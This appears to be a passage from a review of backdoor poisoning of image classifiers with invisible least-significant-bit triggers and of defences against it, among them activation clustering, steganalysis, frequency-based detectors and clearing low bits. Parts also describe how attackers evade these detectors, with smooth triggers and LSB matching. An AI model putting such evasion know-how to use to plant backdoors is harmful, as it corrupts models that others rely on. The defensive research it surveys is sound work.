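A defender who has the training set can use the model to search it for poisoned images. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such method. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, runs all the images with a given label through it, and records the activations in a late layer. For the label "7", genuine 7s activate neurons that respond to the shape of a 7, while the model may classify poisoned 4s as 7s through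 neurons that respond to the trigger. The defender compresses the activations to a few dimensions and checks whether they form two clusters.

Spectral signatures, a method by Tran, Li and Madry from the same year, does not use clusters. For each label, the defender subtracts the average activation and finds the direction in which the remaining activations vary most. Poisoned images often lie far out in this direction, so the defender removes the most extreme images and retrains the model.

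Neither method needs a visible trigger, because the low bits can only change the model's answer if their effect becomes large somewhere inside the network. Li and colleagues did not test either method.

Small triggers may still make these methods less reliable. Xiang and colleagues cite experiments in which such triggers evaded several activation-based defences that had worked well against visible ones. In the CIFAR-10 attack with 200 poisoned images, the poisoned cluster would also be small and easy to miss among the 5,000 genuine images of the target class.

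The broadest evidence on invisible triggers and internal traces comes from October 2026. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, compared ten attacks on four sets of images. They measured how much each trigger changes the image, how far poisoned and clean images separate in the activations, and how strongly the backdoor depends on particular channels, which are groups of neurons that apply the same filter. They then ranked the measurements within each set of images and averaged them, with 0 for the smallest trace. Five of the ten attacks show the pattern:

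| Attack | Image | Activations | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (visible patch) | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack (reduced colour depth) | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Adap-Patch (built to hide in the activations) | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Grond (built to hide in the parameters) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

BppAttack changes the image least of the ten attacks, but its traces inside the model are about as large as those of BadNets, which uses a visible patch. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned, BppAttack scored 0.500 and BadNets 0.507 on a measure of how cleanly the poisoned activations separate from the rest. Across all 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate, smaller changes to the image did not go with smaller traces inside the model. In the parameters, smaller changes went weakly with larger traces. Adap-Patch and Grond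 are designed to reduce the internal traces, but both change the image more than BppAttack does.

The study did not include LSB triggers. BppAttack is the closest of the ten backdoors it tested, since it also makes tiny changes to pixel values across the image, but its attacker controls the training. All ten were universal, so the results provide little evidence about Li and colleagues' source-specific attack. Most of the measurements require the trigger or a list of the poisoned images, which a real defender would not have.

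Tajalli and colleagues therefore also ran ten practical defences, including Neural Cleanse, TABOR, STRIP and spectral signatures. The results depended on both the attack and the defence, and no defence reliably showed how well hidden a backdoor was overall. This may be partly because some defences look for the wrong kind of trigger. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that searches for a fixed pattern of pixels miss triggers such as a change of image style. Such searches may also miss BppAttack's trigger, but they may be less likely to miss the LSB trigger because its average pattern is fixed.

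## Whether tests of the images find the poison

Anyone who has the poisoned images, either as training data or as inputs to a deployed classifier, can look for the trigger directly, without training or testing a model. Li and colleagues themselves write that overwriting the lowest bits disturbs their natural distribution and leaves traces that software can detect. The attack depends on the classifier learning from these same traces.

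### How steganalysis finds overwritten bits

Steganalysis is statistical testing for messages hidden in media files. The classic tests for LSB messages depend on how overwriting the last bit changes a value. It can turn 138 into 139, or 139 into 138, but never 138 into 137, so every value stays within a fixed pair: 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on up to 254 and 255.

In a clean photograph, two pixel values that differ only in their last bit, such as 138 and 139, usually occur unequally often. Suppose 138 occurs 30 times and 139 occurs 18 times. If someone overwrites the last bits with a random-looking message, each of these 48 values is equally likely to end up as 138 or 139, so both counts move towards 24. *Attacks on Steganographic Systems* (Westfeld and Pfitzmann, 2000) introduced the chi-square test, which checks for this levelling. For each pair, the test squares the difference between one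 count and the pair's average, then divides by the average. The clean pair above gives (30 − 24)² / 24 = 1.5. The test adds up these numbers over all the pairs, and an unusually small total suggests a hidden message.

The test assumes that the message contains equal numbers of zeros and ones, as encrypted text does. "Apple" has 16 ones in 40 bits, so hiding it moves each pair towards a 60:40 split instead. To find this trigger, a defender would have to look for any split that is the same in every pair.

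Fridrich, Goljan and Du (2001), in *Reliable Detection of LSB Steganography in Color and Grayscale Images*, developed a method called RS analysis, which also takes account of neighbouring pixels. It divides the image into small groups of pixels and measures how noisy each group is by adding up the differences between neighbours. It then changes some of the values in two ways. An ordinary flip swaps values within a pair, as overwriting does (138 ↔ 139). A shifted flip swaps values across the boundary between pairs (137 ↔ 138 and 139 ↔ 140). A group is regular if the flip makes it noisier and singular if the flip makes it smoother. These examples flip only the middle pixel of three:

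| Pixels | Noise | Noise after ordinary flip | Noise after shifted flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 138, 138, 138 | 0 | 2 (regular) | 2 (regular) |
| 138, 139, 138 | 2 | 0 (singular) | 4 (regular) |
| 138, 138, 139 | 1 | 1 (neither) | 3 (regular) |

Clean photographs have more regular groups than singular ones, by about the same margin for both flips. Random overwriting makes all eight combinations of 138 and 139 equally likely in such a group. The ordinary flip then makes two of the eight noisier and two smoother, so its margin disappears. The shifted flip makes all eight noisier, so its margin grows. The program estimates the length of the message from the gap between the two margins.

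This worked well on photographs. In 331 clean greyscale images of 250 × 350 pixels, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.5% of the pixels. In a larger colour photograph, a short message had flipped about 2.5% of the lowest bits, and the estimates for the three colours were between 2.4% and 2.8%. Fridrich and colleagues concluded that in high-quality images the method would miss only messages below 0.005 bits per pixel. The usual LSB trigger puts 4,000 bits into the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, or 3.9 bits per pixel, which is nearly 800 times that limit.

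CIFAR-10 images are much smaller than these photographs, and Fridrich and colleagues warn that small images give noisier estimates. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pixels, its standard deviation would be about 5% in each colour, which is still small compared with the roughly 50% of lowest bits that the trigger flips.

Joshi and Bhand (2026) got less uniform results in *Adaptive Fuzzy Logic-Based Steganographic Encryption Framework*, where they ran three tests on 1,000 computer-generated images with messages in their lowest bits. RS analysis flagged 80% to 92% of the images, depending on message length, while sample pair analysis, a related method, flagged only 35% to 42%. The chi-square test flagged all of them, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how many clean images it would flag.

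These tests work best against plain overwriting. In a variant called LSB matching, the sender corrects a wrong last bit by randomly adding or subtracting 1, so 138 can become 137 as well as 139. Ker notes in *Steganalysis of LSB Matching in Grayscale Images* that matching has proved much harder to detect. But switching to it might weaken the backdoor, because the upward and downward changes would cancel out on average, and the classifier probably depends on the average shift that overwriting produces.

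The classic tests are also poor at finding messages hidden by a neural network. *SteganoGAN* (2019) describes such a network and reports that StegExpose, a program that combines the chi-square test, RS analysis and two similar methods, detected the network's messages with an AUC of only 0.59. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random image with a message higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

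Neural detectors do much better. *Stego Battlefield* (2026) compared eight detectors on seven neural methods of hiding one image in another. On one collection of photographs, the best two detectors had an AUC of at least 0.98 for every method. But the AUC of SRNet, a well-known detector, ranged from 0.501 to 1.000, so a defender who relies on one detector may miss some kinds of hidden message completely.

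No published study appears to have used steganalysis to search an image training set for backdoor poison. The closest is *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020), which used SRNet to detect adversarial images, which are images slightly altered to fool a model that has no backdoor. SRNet detected 93.3% of the images from one attack. When the attackers used a steganographic method to choose where to alter the images, detection fell to 20.7% and the attack still succeeded about 88% of the time, but the changes had to be almost three times as large.

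### Comparing the lowest bits of different images

The LSB trigger should be easier to find than most hidden messages, because the attacker writes the same plain text into every poisoned image. The following calculation, which does not come from any of these papers, roughly estimates how much easier.

The 3,072 lowest bits of a poisoned CIFAR-10 image hold 76 complete "Apples" and the first four letters of another. Each complete "Apple" contains 16 ones and the partial one contains 12, for a total of 1,228. If the lowest bits of clean images were random, they would contain 1,536 ones on average, with a standard deviation of √3,072 / 2, or about 28. The poisoned image is 308 ones short, or about 11 standard deviations. Such a low count would practically never occur by chance, even among 50,000 images.

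Real low bits are not perfectly random, though. In a black area every value is 0 and ends in 0, and in an overexposed area every value is 255 and ends in 1. If a fifth of the values in a clean picture are 0 and the rest have random last bits, about 1,229 of the last bits are ones, almost exactly as many as in a poisoned image. A defender would have to measure the false alarms on clean images before relying on the count. An attacker could also defeat the test by choosing a text with as many ones as zeros in its bits.

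Comparing images with each other is harder to evade. Two poisoned images agree in all 3,072 lowest bits, whatever the hidden text, while two clean images with random low bits agree in about 1,536, give or take 28. The defender does not need to know the text or compare every pair of images, because sorting the images of one class by their lowest bits puts the poisoned ones next to each other, even if there are only 200 among 5,000 genuine images. Duplicates of a picture would also end up together, but they would match in their higher bits too.

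A shorter text leaves part of the image untouched, but with 200 characters, two poisoned images would still agree in about 2,336 lowest bits, 29 standard deviations above the average for clean pairs. Black or overexposed areas can cause false alarms here too, because the lowest bits of two pictures agree wherever both are black or both are overexposed.

The attacker could evade this comparison only by writing different bits into different images. That would remove the fixed pattern that probably makes the trigger learnable, so the attacker would have to give the classifier another signal to learn.

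### Searching for unusual frequencies

A defender can also look for triggers without assuming that the attacker used the lowest bits. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, did this with the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Colours in photographs mostly change gradually, so low frequencies dominate. Most backdoor triggers have sharp edges or resemble fine noise, so they add high frequencies, which correspond to rapid changes between neighbouring pixels.

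Zeng and colleagues trained a detector on clean images and distorted copies of them. The distortions were white or coloured rectangles, random noise, shadows and faint overlays of other pictures. The detector saw no actual triggers during training. They then tested it on equal numbers of clean and triggered images, including images with the regularised triggers of Li and colleagues. The share of clean images flagged is calculated here from the accuracy they report:

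| Detector trained on | Tested on | L2 triggers found | L0 triggers found | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 99.99% | 100% | 2.3% |
| GTSRB | GTSRB | 100% | 99.94% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 99.95% | 99.98% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10, then tuned | GTSRB | 99.97% | 99.99% | 17% |

Without the transform, a detector working on the ordinary pixel values of CIFAR-10 images found only 56.46% of the L2 triggers and none of the L0 triggers.

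A false-alarm rate of 2.3% is tolerable when cleaning a training set. If an attacker has poisoned 2,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the defender would discard about 1,100 clean images along with almost all the poisoned ones. When Zeng and colleagues applied the CIFAR-10 detector to traffic signs without tuning, its accuracy fell to about 68%. It still found nearly every trigger but flagged most of the clean signs, so it would have been useless for cleaning the data. Tuning it on 100 clean traffic signs and 100 distorted ones raised the accuracy to about 91%.

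Zeng and colleagues did not test LSB triggers. The shifts in an LSB trigger also change direction every few values, which adds high frequencies, but the shifts are so small that the natural noise in a photograph might hide them. So the near-perfect results for the L2 triggers do not show that the detector would find the LSB trigger.

An attacker can also avoid high frequencies. Zeng and colleagues built a "smooth" trigger by repeatedly adjusting a pattern to push images towards the target class and filtering out its high frequencies. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, the smooth trigger succeeded 97.25% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. The detector missed the smooth trigger until they retrained it on images containing that trigger. The retrained detector's accuracy on the smooth trigger was 82.49%, and it also found 89.37% of images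 with other filtered triggers it had not seen. Removing flagged images from the training set cut the attack's success rate to about 18%.

### Removing the trigger without finding it

A defender can destroy an LSB trigger without knowing which images contain it. The usual 500-character text occupies only the two lowest bits of the colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. Setting these two bits to 0 in every colour value lowers each value by at most 3. For example, 136, 137, 138 and 139 all become 136. A poisoned image and its original are identical once both have been treated this way.

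The false labels remain, but Li and colleagues' control test on traffic signs suggests that they should do little harm by themselves. Clearing the least-significant bits of incoming images would also protect a model that already has the backdoor, because the trigger would never reach it.

Clearing the two lowest bits does not always remove the trigger. In a 32 × 32 colour image, it removes texts of up to 768 characters, but Li and colleagues allow an attacker to use four bits. Clearing all four would leave only 16 levels for each colour, which might reduce accuracy on clean images.

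The regularised triggers may also change higher bits, and removing them requires stronger measures. In *DEEPSWEEP*, Qiu and colleagues tried 71 image transformations and selected six. They tried reducing the number of bits per value but did not select it. The six included three median filters, which replace each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and others that shift, rotate or rescale the picture.

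Their defence has two stages. The defender first fine-tunes the backdoored model for five epochs on 10,000 clean images altered by all six transformations. Once the model is in use, the defender alters every incoming image with three of them. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Defence | L2 trigger | L0 trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% (90.0%) | 99.0% (89.5%) |
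| All six transformations on incoming images only | 42.0% (61.0%) | 13.5% (64.5%) |
| Fine-tuning only | 39.0% (78.5%) | 11.0% (80.0%) |
| Both stages | 18.0% (81.0%) | 8.0% (82.5%) |

The full defence works much better than altering the incoming images alone, but it lowers clean accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points. Qiu and colleagues also used these two attacks to choose the transformations, so the results may somewhat overstate how well the defence works. They did not test LSB triggers. Median filtering would probably scramble the hidden text, but for the usual CIFAR-10 trigger, clearing two bits is simpler and alters the pictures far less.

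Ordinary file compression may disarm a trigger even if nobody intends it to. Lossy formats such as JPEG save space by discarding fine detail, and Duan, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Backdoor Attack via JPEG Compression*, acknowledge that this can inadvertently weaken invisible triggers. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, measured the effect by compressing both clean and poisoned images with a neural compression program. They tested BppAttack, which reduces colour depth, WaNet, which warps the image, and FTrojan, which makes small changes to an image's frequencies. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10 after compression:

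| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 12.5% | 10.7% |
| BppAttack | 44.2% | 13.1% |
| WaNet | 77.6% | 16.7% |

With ResNet-18, the warping survived best. With MobileNetV2, a smaller network, all three attacks succeeded less than a fifth of the time. The standard JPEG 2000 format gave results similar to those of the neural program on CIFAR-10. However, attackers can design triggers that survive compression.

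Li, Chen and Chen did not include LSB triggers. JPEG does not preserve exact pixel values, so it would probably destroy most of the hidden text. An attacker would therefore need to supply the poisoned images in a lossless format such as PNG. A defender might still detect the trigger if the photographs were once JPEG files. Fridrich and colleagues point out that JPEG compression leaves a characteristic pattern in the pixel values, and that a defender can detect even very small later changes because they do not fit this pattern.

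The LSB trigger may be fragile even when the poisoned images are not transformed. *Poison Ink* (2021), a paper on another invisible attack, reports that an LSB attack failed on CIFAR-10 under this condition, whereas Li and colleagues report a success rate of 96.6%. Differences in the length of the hidden text or in the training might explain the gap.
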